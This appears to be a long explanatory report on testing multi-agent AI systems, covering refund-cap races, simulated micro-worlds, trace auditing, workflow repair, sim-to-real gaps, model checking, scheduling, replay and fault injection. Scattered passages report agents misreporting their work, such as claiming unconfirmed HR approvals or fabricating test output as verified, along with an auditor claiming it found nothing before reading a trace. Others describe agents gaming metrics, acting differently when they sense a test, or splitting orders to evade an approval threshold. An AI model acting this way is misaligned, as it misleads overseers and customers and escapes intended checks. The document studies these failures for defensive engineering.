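In one example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that leaves out the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with required fields would have shown that information was missing. A reviewer could notice the free-text handoff without predicting this particular mistake.

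Reid and colleagues point out that a system can have several risk factors and still work well. One of their ten risk factors is that interacting agents may do things that no agent does alone. This gives reviewers a reason to test the whole system, but it doesn't show them what to look for.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) makes the stronger claim that one can predict which arrangement of agents suits a task. The study compared a single agent with four kinds of multi-agent system in 260 configurations, using three families of models and six benchmarks. Multi-agent systems did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial reasoning that could be divided into parts, and up to 70% worse on planning in which each step depended on the last. A statistical model built from these results identified the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back to test it.

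This is a good result compared with guessing among five arrangements, which would be right 20% of the time, although always choosing the most frequent winner would be a fairer comparison. The method could help a company avoid dividing up a task that one agent should do alone. But it predicts how well agents complete tasks, which may be only weakly related to how often they break rules. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 32% of tasks when it saw only the system's replies, but just 4% without breaking a rule.

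### Kinds of fault and their rates

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate four predictions: what kind of fault a design allows, whether it will occur in a particular system, how often, and how much damage it will do. The earlier report by Reid and colleagues similarly separates identifying what could happen from analysing its likelihood and impact. Hazard analysis and lists of risk factors are good at identifying kinds of fault, but the other three predictions usually require measurements.

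| Fault in the refund example | What a reviewer can find in the design | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Two agents can read the ledger before either pays | How often two agents handle the same customer at once, and how long each takes between reading and paying |
| Loop | Each credit notice invites another complaint | What share of notices leads to another paid complaint |
| Shortcut | The company rates agents on closed tickets, and they can pay without checking | How often agents skip the check |

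Some faults occur only when a threshold is crossed. In the server example, a reviewer could see that two agents act on an hour-old report. But the swings keep growing only if the agents together correct more than 100% of the gap, and nobody can read this percentage from the agents' instructions.

The design sometimes does limit the damage. If three agents each make one $25 payment after reading an empty ledger, they exceed the cap by at most $35. The feedback loop has no such limit unless the payment software enforces the cap. On average, the loop would cost five times as much if 90% of credits led to another credit as it would if 50% did, but the design documents would be the same in both cases.

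Companies can't easily get these numbers from outside sources. Reid and colleagues note that public incident databases mostly contain dramatic failures, while companies rarely report the subtler ones they find internally. Rates measured with one model may also be wrong for another, as the comparison by Ma and colleagues shows.

This makes conventional risk assessment difficult, because it requires a company to list everything a system will do before approving it. Reid and colleagues say that many agent systems never get past the experimental stage because assessors won't approve behaviour they can't characterise. The usual solution is to restrict the agent to a narrow task, which also makes it less useful. They suggest that the agent could instead submit each plan for approval, or that the company could give it more responsibility as evidence builds up, as it would with an apprentice. Unlike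 with an apprentice, though, nobody can hold an agent to account for its mistakes.

A company doesn't need to know the rate of every fault. If the payment software checks the total and pays in a single step, the $40 cap holds no matter how often the agents would otherwise have exceeded it. Measuring fault rates matters most for rules that software can't enforce so simply, such as one that allows an email to promise a discount only after the committee has approved it.

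## What can simulated workplaces reveal before deployment?

A design review can show that several agents may pay the same customer, but not how often their payments will exceed the cap. A company can measure this in a simulated workplace, where the payments aren't real and the tester can rerun the same quarter as often as the budget allows.

### Building a micro-world for the refund cap

The tester starts by choosing an operation, such as paying credits, and the rule it must not break, in this case the $40 cap. A program has to be able to check the rule, so the rule must be worded exactly. For example, it must specify whether a free replacement counts towards the $40, and whether a credit counts when an agent approves it or when the customer receives it. If the staff handbook doesn't answer these questions, the company has found a gap in the handbook before running any agent.

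Next, the tester supplies the facts that decide whether the rule held. Ma and colleagues' payments world has a customer, a ledger and a handbook that contains the cap. Agents can search the handbook and read the ledger as a list of payments, but no tool adds up the total or blocks a payment that would exceed the cap. If the software blocked such payments, testers could not tell whether agents keep to the cap by themselves. Five service agents can each pay the customer once, up to $20 without approval, so together they can pay up to $100. A finance agent decides on larger requests.

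A simulated workplace also needs the pressures of a real one. Checking the ledger takes six simulated minutes, and agents have six to ten minutes to handle a ticket. A credit above a threshold of $10 to $15 adds two points to the customer's satisfaction score, and paying nothing subtracts one point. Agents see the score when they close the ticket, and it is the main target for two of the five service agents.

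The tester then changes one condition at a time and compares the results. Isolating a single condition can be difficult. Ma and colleagues increased the pressure on the agents by changing the wording of the prompt, the performance dashboard and the manager's warnings together, so their results show only the combined effect of the three changes.

In their tests of incident reports, the researchers separated the effects of rank and power more carefully. In the main experiment, a vice-president wrongly blamed an outside vendor for an outage, and reviewers repeated this claim more often than when it came from an intern. But the vice-president also controlled the reviewers' staffing and performance ratings. In 48 further runs, the researchers kept the claim identical but attributed it to either a vice-president or an engineer, each with and without this power. Power raised the share of wrong conclusions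 by 25 percentage points, while the higher title lowered it by 8. Power therefore seems to matter more than rank, although a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time in so few runs.

Changing one condition at a time takes fewer runs than testing every combination, but it can miss faults that need two conditions at once. With five on/off conditions and 20 runs per setting, a baseline and five single changes take 6 × 20 = 120 runs, while all 2⁵ = 32 combinations take 640. In the earlier server example, the growing swings required both a second agent and an old report. A tester who started with one agent and a current report, and changed only one of these at a time, would have missed them.

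### Counting failures, catches and completed tasks separately

Ma and colleagues record six things about each run: whether the risky interaction took place, whether a step went wrong, whether the agents broke the rule, whether the damage reached a final decision or someone outside, whether a later step stopped it, and whether the agents completed the task. Recording the first prevents the common mistake of counting a run as a success when the risky interaction never happened. If a customer contacts only one agent, for example, the run can't show whether several agents would jointly exceed the cap, so the tester should leave it out.

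In the payments world, credits reach the customer at once, so no later step can catch a breach. To see why the separate counts matter, suppose instead that the company holds all credits until a nightly check. Four invented runs might end as follows:

| Credits approved | Cap broken? | Caught before payment? | Customer's problems settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 and $20 | No | Nothing to catch | Yes |
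| $20, $20 and $15 | Yes | No | Yes |
| $20, $20 and $15 | Yes | Yes, the check cancels the last credit | Partly |
| None | No | Nothing to catch | No |

A tester who looked only at whether the agents settled the customer's problems would rate an uncaught $55 in credits as highly as the permitted $35. A tester who looked only at overpayments would count the run without any credits as a success, and would miss that only the nightly check prevented an overpayment in another run.

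Measures of speed can mislead in the same way. In the incident reports, reviewers under the powerful vice-president opened the least evidence, yet they finished in 36 minutes on average, compared with 43 to 44 minutes in the other conditions, and missed fewer deadlines.

The definition of a failure also affects the count. The credits exceeded $40 in 48 of the 60 payment runs, but Ma and colleagues count only 47 as interaction failures. Their definition requires at least two paying agents and no single payment above $20, which excludes cases where one agent overspends.

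A program can read all of this from the ledger, but some rules concern the meaning of a text. In the test with restricted data, the researchers placed a unique code in each protected field, and a program that searched the agents' answers for these codes found them in 32 of 90. A language-model judge, which had to quote the passage it relied on, found restricted information in 70. The agents had often paraphrased it, for example by describing a confidential budget figure as "18% unfavorable variance".

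A list of typical phrases for each field came much closer, flagging 64 of the 70 answers and none of the other 20. Such a list may be a good compromise for a company, since it costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. However, these comparisons treat the judge's verdicts as correct, so an answer that both methods misclassified would not appear as an error.

### Auditing the traces

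The ledger shows that the cap was exceeded, but not where a control could have prevented it. Ma and colleagues therefore give an auditing agent the trace and the company's policies, including documents that no agent opened during the run. The policies let the auditor distinguish an agent that lacked a rule from one that ignored it. The auditor doesn't receive the simulation's source code, the name of the risk or the score.

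For each finding, the auditor fills in a fixed form with the place where agents or their records met, the first step that went wrong, the path from that step to the damage, the damage itself, and a proposed repair. Every piece of evidence must include a step number and an exact quotation, and a program checks that the quotation appears in that step.

The researchers gave the auditor 100 traces, 20 from each micro-world. In 44 of them, the failure that the world was designed to test had occurred, and the auditor flagged all 44. It also reported findings in 33 of the other 56:

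| Micro-world | Flagged when the target failure occurred | Flagged when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated payments | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Incident reports | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Discount handoffs | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Restricted data | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Contract routing | 4 of 4 | 16 of 16 |

These 33 are not all false alarms, because each trace's label covers only one kind of failure, while the auditor may report any. In one payments run, the total stayed within $40, but an agent closed a ticket by promising the customer priority support and a fixed price, which it had no tool to set up. Other agents treated the promise as already carried out and told the customer that the concessions remained in place, although the account records were empty. In a run with restricted data, no protected field reached the employee, but the assistant claimed that HR had confirmed a colleague's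 move to another team when HR had only asked a follow-up question.

In the contract world, agents send an approver a summary of the legal review, but the summary form has no field for the reviewer's name. The approver therefore usually can't tell whether a qualified reviewer read the contract. This weakness exists even when the right reviewer did the work, so the auditor flagged all 16 of those traces.

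It is less clear how many of the 33 reports are correct. Ma and colleagues checked four in detail, chosen because the evidence was easy to trace, and classified two as further interaction risks and two as operational failures. Another model, GPT-5 mini, judged all 37 findings in these traces to be supported. But it also accepted all 73 findings that two other versions of the auditor made in such traces, so its approval is weak evidence that the findings are correct.

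The auditor's flags are therefore not a reliable way to estimate how often a particular rule is broken. Here, they would have given a count of 77 target failures instead of 44. The ledger is better for counting breaches of the cap, while the auditor is more useful for finding problems that nobody thought to measure.

The fixed form made the findings much easier to check. A program could trace the evidence to the right steps for 80 of 81 findings with the form, but for only 42 of 87 in the same model's free-text reports. The free-text reports also identified all 44 target failures and contained many quotations, but 55 of the 100 gave no step numbers. The form therefore improved the references more than the detection. The high tracing rate is also unsurprising, because the auditor could check its references before submitting the form. An accurate quotation may still not prove the claim it is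 cited for.

The choice of auditor matters too. With the same form, DeepSeek V4 Pro also flagged all 44 failures, while Grok 4.20 flagged only 18. Grok often requested parts of the trace, then reported finding nothing before the text arrived. A company that relies on such audits should check that the auditor has read the trace, especially when it reports no problems. Each audit with the original model took about seven minutes and 300,000 input tokens, so auditing every run can become expensive.

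The same procedure works on traces from outside the micro-worlds. Ma and colleagues applied it to 100 traces from MAST, the public collection of multi-agent failures, and the auditor reported 29 findings. In one trace, an agent wrote that it still had to install a software library, then wrote out the output it expected from a test. A planning agent mistook the expected output for a real result and declared the repair verified. The quotations in all 29 findings matched the traces, but the researchers did not determine how many problems the auditor missed.

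### Repairing the workflow and testing it again

A repair agent then uses the findings to change the simulated workflow. It can add an approval step, restrict a tool or require certain fields in a handoff. It can't replace the models, remove agents, rewrite the task or change the scoring, since any of these could make the failure disappear without solving the problem. A separate reviewing agent accepts the changes or sends them back. Each world took between one and four rounds.

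In the payments trace that led to the repair, four agents paid one customer a total of $54.99. The repair moved the calculation of the total into the payment software, which now refuses any credit that would exceed the cap. The refund example at the start suggested the same repair.

When Ma and colleagues ran each repaired world 20 times, only 3 of the 100 runs showed the target failure, though fresh audits found other problems in 30. The 3% can't be compared with the 44% from the first audit, which isn't a failure rate before repair because the researchers had deliberately selected traces with and without failures.

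The effect of the repairs is also hard to separate from that of the model. All the retests used GPT-5.6 Sol, and the study reports this model's failure rate before repair only for the payments world, where it broke the cap in two of six runs. In the incident reports, the related model GPT-5.6 Terra never blamed the vendor in 12 runs, even without a repair. The absence of this error in the 20 retests might therefore be due more to the model than to the repair. The payments result is more convincing because the software itself enforces the cap there.

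A repair can also prevent a failure by stopping agents from finishing their work. The researchers classified all eight findings from the fresh audits of the incident reports as operational failures. The main problem was that the new evidence check blocked well-supported conclusions, so agents could not finish their reports. With a revised check, agents completed all 20 reports in another batch.

In other worlds, the measures of completed work are too weak to rule out this problem. A run with restricted data counts as completed if the final answer contains at least one relevant keyword. In one retest, the repaired workflow rejected all three of the assistant's requests to the finance specialist because they lacked required fields. The assistant then told the employee, based on a public directory, that a budget allocation was pending and advised the employee to confirm it. The run counted as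 completed, with no restricted data reaching the employee, even though the specialist had contributed nothing.

In every contract retest, the workflow escalated the contract instead of approving it. This was correct, because every contract had serious defects. But a workflow that escalated all contracts, sound or not, would have scored the same. To find out whether the repair is usable, the researchers would also have to test sound contracts and count how many the workflow approves.

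Ma and colleagues set four conditions for accepting a repair. The changes must stay within the permitted parts of the workflow, the reviewing agent must approve them, the new runs must show no unresolved interaction failure, and the workflow must retain at least 95% of its useful work. Read strictly, the third condition rules out the repaired payments and discount workflows, because the fresh audits established further interaction risks in five payments runs and nine discount runs. The repairs can still be useful, but the company would have to write down the newly discovered rules, repair the workflow again and repeat the test.

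### From simulation to a pilot

Simulation is only the beginning of the testing that Reid and colleagues recommend in their 2025 report. They describe four stages, each of which exposes the company to more possible harm than the one before:

1. **Simulation.** Agents work in simplified scenarios that show how they coordinate and handle conflicts. The refund micro-world belongs here.
2. **Sandbox.** The tester connects the agents to realistic but isolated systems, such as a copy of the company's ticketing software.
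3. **Pilot.** The agents handle a limited number of real cases under additional controls and closer human supervision.
4. **Monitored deployment.** The company watches for known failures and gives staff and customers ways to report new ones.

Each stage provides a prediction for the next. If the agents exceed the cap in 5% of sandbox runs but in 20% of pilot cases, the company should find out why before expanding the pilot. However, Reid and colleagues warn that close supervision can hide coordination problems. A supervisor who notices a second credit and cancels it protects the customer account but also removes evidence of what the agents would have done alone. The pilot should therefore record the payments the agents proposed as well as those that went through.

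The agents in a simulation should have the same models, prompts and tools as the deployed agents. Reid and colleagues advise treating an agent with even a new tool or a reworded prompt as a different agent, because small changes can have large effects. They suggest testing several versions of a prompt that express the same intention. If the refund cap holds with one version and fails with another, ordinary maintenance could bring the fault back.

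Another suggestion is to multiply the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for differences from the real workplace. For example, if the cap is exceeded in 4% of runs, a factor of three gives a planning estimate of 12%. The size of the factor depends on how much the tester trusts the simulation, so it is largely a matter of judgement.

This method fails when the simulated rate is zero, because any multiple of zero is still zero. The tester could instead use the highest rate that the runs have not ruled out. A factor above one also assumes that the simulation understates the problem, but a simulation that deliberately puts agents under pressure may overstate it.

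A company can simulate its own agents with exact copies, but it can only guess how other organisations' agents will behave. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation controls every agent, systems in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. They list evaluating multi-agent systems as one of the gaps in current methods. To test the refund workflow, the company might need several versions of a customer's agent, from one that accepts the first offer to one that files a new complaint after every credit.

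### Larger and longer simulations

Other simulations cover many interactions at once, but less precisely than a test of a single rule. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes an open-source environment from Microsoft in which agents representing buyers and sellers search for each other, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and complete purchases. The buyers and businesses are invented, and the researchers measure how much the participants benefit and how easily others can manipulate the agents.

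This kind of environment is better suited than a micro-world to studying what happens when most customers have agents, but less suited to finding out why a particular rule was broken, because a fall in the total benefit could have many causes. The tester would still need a trace and a precise rule to locate the fault.

Some faults appear only after agents have responded to each other several times. Reid and colleagues give an invented example from a retailer. One agent tries to keep products in stock, while another tries to reduce the money tied up in inventory:

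1. The stock agent orders more of a product that sometimes sells out.
2. The cash agent delays the orders.
3. The stock agent marks every order as critical.
4. The cash agent requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000.
5. The stock agent splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999.

The company then loses its bulk discounts, overstocks some products and runs short of others. A test that ended after the first order would have shown only sensible restocking.

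The start-up Emergence has run simulated societies of agents for days at a time. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, told Mishra in an interview for the business outlet Verdict that worlds with identical starting conditions, including the same rules, roles and tools, developed very differently depending on the model. This makes the model a plausible cause, but Nitta also says that small differences grow over time. If so, two worlds with the same model could also diverge, and the researchers would need several runs with each model to measure how much it contributed. Nitta gives no figures, and Emergence sells a method for making agents more predictable.

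Longer simulations also mean fewer repetitions on the same budget. A budget of 1,000 simulated days allows 100 runs of ten days or ten runs of 100 days. Short runs are better at finding a fault that occurs early but rarely, while long runs are better at finding one that develops slowly. A company could use its own records to choose the run length, for example by checking how many days usually pass between a customer's first and last complaint in a quarter.

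### How well do simulated results carry over?

The failure rate in a micro-world applies only to the situation it simulates. In the payments world, the customer always opens five tickets and asks for compensation without mentioning earlier credits, so the 78% failure rate there doesn't mean the cap would fail for 78% of a company's customers.

To estimate the overall rate, a company has to multiply the failure rate in each situation by the share of customers in that situation, and add up the results. Suppose one customer in 200 behaves like the simulated customer, and the cap never fails for anyone else. The overall rate would then be 0.5% × 78%, or 0.39%. For 100,000 customers, that would be 390 breaches per quarter. The company can estimate the share of such customers from its ticket history and take their failure rate from the micro-world.

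The second number depends on whether simulated customers behave like real ones. To test this, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. They compared the results with those from 31 language models playing the same customers. The models were too cooperative. They tended to give all their information at once, showed little real uncertainty and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. This made the tasks easier, so agents succeeded more often than they did with people.

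Zhou and colleagues combined several measures of behaviour, task success and feedback into a realism score out of 100. The best simulator scored 76, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not always more realistic, as Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly higher than GPT-5.

On task success alone, simulated customers sometimes came close to human ones. The researchers grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared success rates within each group. With GPT-4o as the customer, success rates differed from those with people by about 10 percentage points on average, not much more than the 8 points between groups of people. With HumanLike-7B, a model trained to seem human, the average difference was 22 points. A company should therefore test its simulated customers against people on the outcome it cares about, since a simulated customer that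 doesn't sound human may still lead to realistic results.

In a test of the refund cap, a simulated customer who is too cooperative would probably complain less and make the workflow look safer than it is. Ma and colleagues avoid this by telling their customer to seek compensation from several agents, but that instruction could make the workflow look worse than it would with ordinary customers. Having people play the customer in a sample of runs would show how much using a simulated customer affects the results. Even then, the participants would be following instructions, without their own money at stake.

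When a language model also evaluates the runs, it can introduce another error. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.1 rated conversation quality higher than people did, by 18% of the rating scale. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing the model's judgments with people's on a representative sample, and repeating the comparison whenever the evaluator or the system changes.

In the retests by Ma and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol served as the agents under test, the customer, the auditor and the judge of meaning. If the model tends to overlook a certain kind of false claim, it may make that claim as an agent and then accept it as the judge. Using several different models would reduce this risk, although they could still share a weakness. The payments result depends least on the model's judgment, because the ledger shows whether the cap held.

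Scores from records can also misjudge an agent's service. *τ*-bench, the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used, compares the final database with an expected result. A run passes only if the two match exactly and the agent's replies contain all the required information (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026). People's opinions of the service had little relation to this score. An agent can make the correct changes and still leave the customer frustrated, or solve the problem in a valid way that the benchmark's designers did not expect.

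Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test. In the world with restricted data, Ma and colleagues use an automatic check to keep words that name the risk out of the prompts. Other details, such as a customer who makes five complaints in twelve days, could still give the simulation away. The researchers don't report whether any agents noticed. An agent that recognised the test might follow the rules more carefully, or might take more risks because it believes no real customer is involved. To look for this effect, a tester could compare runs that differ only in how realistic the records look, and search the agents' messages for remarks about a test.

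Finally, a small world contains only the rules and actions its builder thought of. In the payments world, a fixed plan assigns each ticket to an agent, and the software blocks messages between agents about earlier compensation. Real agents might warn one another about a customer, or agree to share the remaining allowance. The auditor can notice some rules the builder forgot, as it did when an agent granted a credit that finance had rejected. But it can't find failures that involve a tool or a kind of customer missing from the simulation.

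The best check on all these problems is to compare simulated failures with those in production. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports this comparison for language models, with simulations based on a uniform sample of real traffic. In 92% of cases where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. It predicted these changes better than a test with deliberately difficult prompts did, and estimated the rate more accurately for six of nine categories of disallowed content.

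The simulation was less useful for smaller changes. It had a lower error than the difficult prompts in only two of five categories, and a lower error than assuming the previous rate in three of nine. Real traffic therefore seems most useful for detecting large changes, provided the company already runs a similar system.

These results may not carry over to several agents that change shared records. If a new agent pays $10 where the old one paid $20, the customer's recorded reply may no longer make sense, and the tester then has to simulate the rest of the conversation. Ma and colleagues did not compare the failure rates in their micro-worlds with those of a live system, so we don't know how well the micro-worlds predict real failures. A company could test this for its own refund workflow by using last quarter's tickets to predict how many customers will exceed the cap next quarter, then counting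 them in the ledger when that quarter ends.

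## How can testers find faults that depend on rare timing?

A race condition may occur only when two agents overlap by a few seconds, so a test with a few dozen runs can easily miss it. If a fault occurs independently in each run with probability p, the chance that it appears in none of n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5% and the fault does not appear in n runs, we can rule out a fault rate of p or higher with 95% confidence.

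| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ma and colleagues tested each repaired workflow 20 times. A repair that passed all 20 runs could still fail about one time in seven. The last row also implies that testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that has a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring in each run. A company with 10,000 refunds a week would encounter such a fault about ten times a week. But if a simulated run takes five minutes, 3,000 runs take 250 hours of computing time.

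These numbers apply only if the test has the same timing as the real system. The DynamoDB outage required an unusual delay, and if the test computers never produce one, 3,000 runs are no more likely to find the fault than 20. Several methods let testers control the timing, or analyze it without running the system, instead of waiting for a rare coincidence.

We can illustrate these methods with the earlier lost update in a ledger that stores only a running total. Suppose the support and billing agents each read the total, add $10 and write the result. The total should rise from $0 to $20, but if both read $0 before either writes, it ends at $10.

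### Model checking

A model checker is a program that explores every state a simplified design can reach. In the example, a state consists of the ledger total and each agent's progress: not started, holding a number it has read, or finished. There are only 12 reachable states. In two of them both agents have finished, one with a total of $20 and one with $10. The tester specifies that the total must be $20 at the end, and the checker reports a sequence that breaks the rule:

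1. Support reads $0.
2. Billing reads $0.
3. Support writes $10.
4. Billing writes $10.

The tester can then add a version check to the design and run the checker again. If the checker explores every state and finds no violation, no order of steps in that design can cause one.

The number of states grows quickly with the size of the system. For S-Bus, the software that tracks what agents have read, Khan used a model checker to explore all 20,763,484 states of a design with three agents and found no violation. With four agents, Khan had to reduce the design to 2,811,301 states to keep the search manageable. The searches are still quick compared with running agents. Khan's *Verified Detection* reports one that covered more than nine million states in 38 seconds.

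A fault found with two agents also exists with ten, because the other eight could do nothing. But a design that is safe with three agents may fail with four. Khan therefore also used a proof checker, which confirmed S-Bus's main safety properties for any number of agents.

Neither method examines the software that companies would run. Khan checked an abstract version of S-Bus, and only ordinary tests check that the actual program matches it. Like S-Bus, this version misses anything an agent learns elsewhere and can't show whether the agents' contributions fit together. The main model in *Verified Detection* has a single store of records, so it can't show faults between copies of a database. It also treats each save as a single step, although an email or payment may take effect earlier.

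The checker can account for a language model's unpredictable decisions. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents a decision as a branch, such as "approve or request changes", and the checker explores both outcomes, even if the model would almost always choose the same one.

In one system, an agent writes the rules by which other agents exchange messages and share locks. A model checker searches the rules for faults, and the agent revises the rules to fix each fault found. In one task, seven agents write a survey paper. The checker found that a coordinating agent could stop before another had finished its revisions, leaving three more agents waiting forever. After two revisions to the rules, the checker explored 7.7 million states without finding a fault. All 48 sets of rules eventually passed, 30 of them at the first attempt, and no check took more than a minute.

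However, agents don't always follow verified rules. Using the same monitoring software for both groups, Xia and colleagues found that 14.1% of runs with verified rules got stuck, compared with 31.1% of runs with unverified rules. The monitor blocks messages and locks that aren't in the rules, but it doesn't enforce the order of steps. In the study's main comparison, agents caused deadlocks in 8.8% of monitored runs by taking steps in the wrong order. A design check is therefore most useful for rules that software enforces, such as a version check in the ledger.

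### Controlled scheduling

With controlled scheduling, testers run the real software but choose which agent acts next. The software around the agents holds every tool call and releases one at a time. In the ledger example, the tester could try all six possible orders of the two reads and two writes. *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs*, by Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues, describes CHESS, a tool that does a similar systematic search of the orders in which a conventional program's threads can run.

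Longer workflows have too many possible orders to try them all, so the tester has to choose some at random. Tossing a coin before each step to decide which agent goes next works badly. Suppose a fault appears only if agent A completes ten steps before agent B takes its first. The chance that ten tosses in a row all pick A is 1 in 1,024.

*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) proposed a better method. The scheduler gives each participant a random priority and, at each step, runs the highest-priority participant that is not waiting for something. This finds the fault in the coin example half the time. To find faults that require a switch partway through, the scheduler also gives the acting participant a low priority at a few randomly chosen steps.

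The chance of finding a given fault in one run is at least

1 / (n · k^(d−1)).

Here n is the number of agents, and k is the maximum number of steps they take in total. The depth d of a fault is the smallest number of ordering conditions needed to trigger it. The lost update has a depth of 2, because support must read before billing writes, and billing must write before support does. If the scheduler interrupts support between its read and its write, billing can finish, and support then overwrites the new total.

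With three agents, 50 steps in total and a depth of 2, each run has at least a 1/(3 × 50), or 1 in 150, chance of finding the fault. About 450 runs would give a 95% chance of finding it, however rarely the agents overlap in real work. At a depth of 3, the guaranteed chance per run falls to 1 in 7,500, and the tester would need about 22,500 runs.

The real chance of exposing the fault is often better than the bound. For example, if ten steps lie between support's read and its write, the scheduler can interrupt at any of them. The tester can also improve the bound by counting only the steps that touch shared records. With ten such steps, the bound is 1 in 30, and about 90 runs are enough.

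Burckhardt and colleagues found all the known faults in six test programs, faster than earlier studies had reported. They also found previously unknown faults in the Mozilla and Internet Explorer browsers. These are conventional programs, which normally do the same thing given the same input in the same order. But a language-model agent may read the ledger again before writing in one run and not in the next. If it takes the risky steps in half of the runs, the tester needs about 900 runs instead of 450.

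There is less evidence about how agents respond to such conflicts. Yang and colleagues call for benchmarks that measure whether agents anticipate a conflict, notice it from a failed write or an outdated read, and resolve it. They also want to measure how agents behave without concurrency control, which would show the most common faults.

### Replaying recorded model outputs

Running live agents hundreds of times is expensive, and their varying decisions make it hard to isolate the effect of timing. Testers can instead record the model's outputs once and replay them, so that only the timing changes. Asking the model again would not reliably reproduce a run. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that hosted models give varying answers even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random choices.

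A recording is valid only while the agent receives the same input. Suppose that in the recorded run, support finished first, so billing read $10 and wrote $20. The tester then replays the run in an order in which both agents read $0. The recording becomes invalid when billing reads $0, because the model never responded to that input, but the replay still writes billing's recorded $20. That is the correct total, so the test misses the lost update.

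The tester could instead store each output with the input that produced it. Each agent in the example can read only $0 or $10, so four recordings cover all six orders. A longer workflow has many more possible inputs, and the tester needs a rule for those without a recording. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a fixed list of tool replies isn't enough if the agent makes different requests. When a recording is missing, the replay could stop or call the live model, but with a live call, timing is no longer the only thing that varies.

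Runs can diverge considerably after a live model call. *The Replay Gap* (2026) reports an experiment that replayed agents' actions up to a certain point and then let a model continue. The replayed part had one mismatch in 11,702 actions. After that point, the actions differed from the original even in control runs that kept the same model, with an average difference ranging from 0.09 to 0.72 on a scale where 0 means identical actions. A tester who changes the timing and then calls the model live should therefore repeat both the original order and the changed one, to avoid mistaking ordinary variation for an effect of timing.

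Replays can also differ in ways that the transcript doesn't show. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. Of these, 42 matched the originals in their printed output, database changes and test results. When Liu and Lu reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 matched. Some replays had the same outputs and test results but different hidden states. In one pair, for example, the same call returned the same reply but changed the database differently.

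Testers can keep the recording of a faulty run as a permanent test. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that replays some parts of a run and executes others with new code. In one of the paper's six incidents, a refund tool uses an order number as the refund amount. The tester replays the model's faulty request and runs the repaired tool, which should now reject it. In all six incidents, the tests failed with the faulty code and passed with the repaired code. If the tester replayed every part of the run, the test failed even after the repair, because the repaired tool never ran.

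Chronicle is less suitable for the lost update. It raises an error if a step happens more or fewer times than in the recording, but not if the same steps happen in a different order. It also can't record tool calls that run at the same time. Chawla and Koul suggest that adding a check on the order would take little work. Their six incidents use simulated model outputs and involve no interacting agents, so they show that the method works but not how well it would handle races.

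### Fault injection

Fault injection deliberately creates conditions that are rare in normal work. Suppose the support agent takes ten seconds between reading the total and writing it, and other agents write to the same record once an hour on average. The formula for stale reads gives a 0.3% chance of a conflict per run, so the tester needs about 1,080 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. If the tester adds a five-minute delay before the write, the chance per run rises to about 8%, and 35 runs are enough. A conflict in these runs shows that the fault can occur, but the 8% doesn't measure how often it occurs in normal work.

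AWS's guidance for agent systems, *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, recommends injecting handoff timeouts, corrupted handoffs and simultaneous requests that could expose races. It also lists lost, duplicated and out-of-order messages as faults to test for. In the ledger example, the tester could deliver support's request twice to see whether the customer receives $20 from support alone, or remove the current total from a handoff to see whether the next agent asks for it. Testers can run these tests in a shared test environment, which catches new faults sooner, or in a separate one, which disturbs fewer people.

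*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) combined fault injection with replay. Xu recorded 96 model responses requesting changes to alerts, tickets and cases, then reused them while varying the faults and safeguards. The most difficult fault is a crash after a change has taken effect but before the agent receives confirmation. Such a crash must occur within a brief interval, so ordinary tests would rarely produce it, but Xu could trigger it on demand.

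Each of the simpler systems made the same change more than once in 117 of 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests. The full system, which never did, records each action before starting it, gives it a unique code (an idempotency key) and, after a crash, checks the external system to see whether the change was made. When Xu removed only this check, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials with a crash after the change, the software couldn't determine whether the change had taken effect. An idempotency key can therefore prevent a second $10 credit but leave the company unsure whether the customer received the first.

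The full system completed about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also required a stored record of each action before marking it as finished. When Xu made record storage fail, 75 of 100 trials remained unresolved. Xu built the systems and the test environment and ran everything on one computer at a time, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment on messages between agents, with more than 29,000 runs of 100 tasks, including online shopping, office work and programming. The researchers delayed, removed, shortened or altered messages, or replaced them with old ones. They compared each faulty run with a clean run of the same task, and excluded 318 of 16,200 planned faults because the run ended before the fault could happen. Without this check, a tester might count a fault that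 never occurred as one that the agents survived.

Of the 15,882 faults that occurred, 80.2% ended in a failed task. This figure includes tasks that would have failed anyway. Some tasks also required the supporting evidence to arrive, so a run could fail even if its answer was right.

Among failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble, but the share varied by type of fault. It was 76.2% when part of a message was missing. Agents kept working with these incomplete messages, which looked normal. The share was 10% for outdated messages, the fault most like a stale read, and zero when a handoff of evidence came too late or never arrived.

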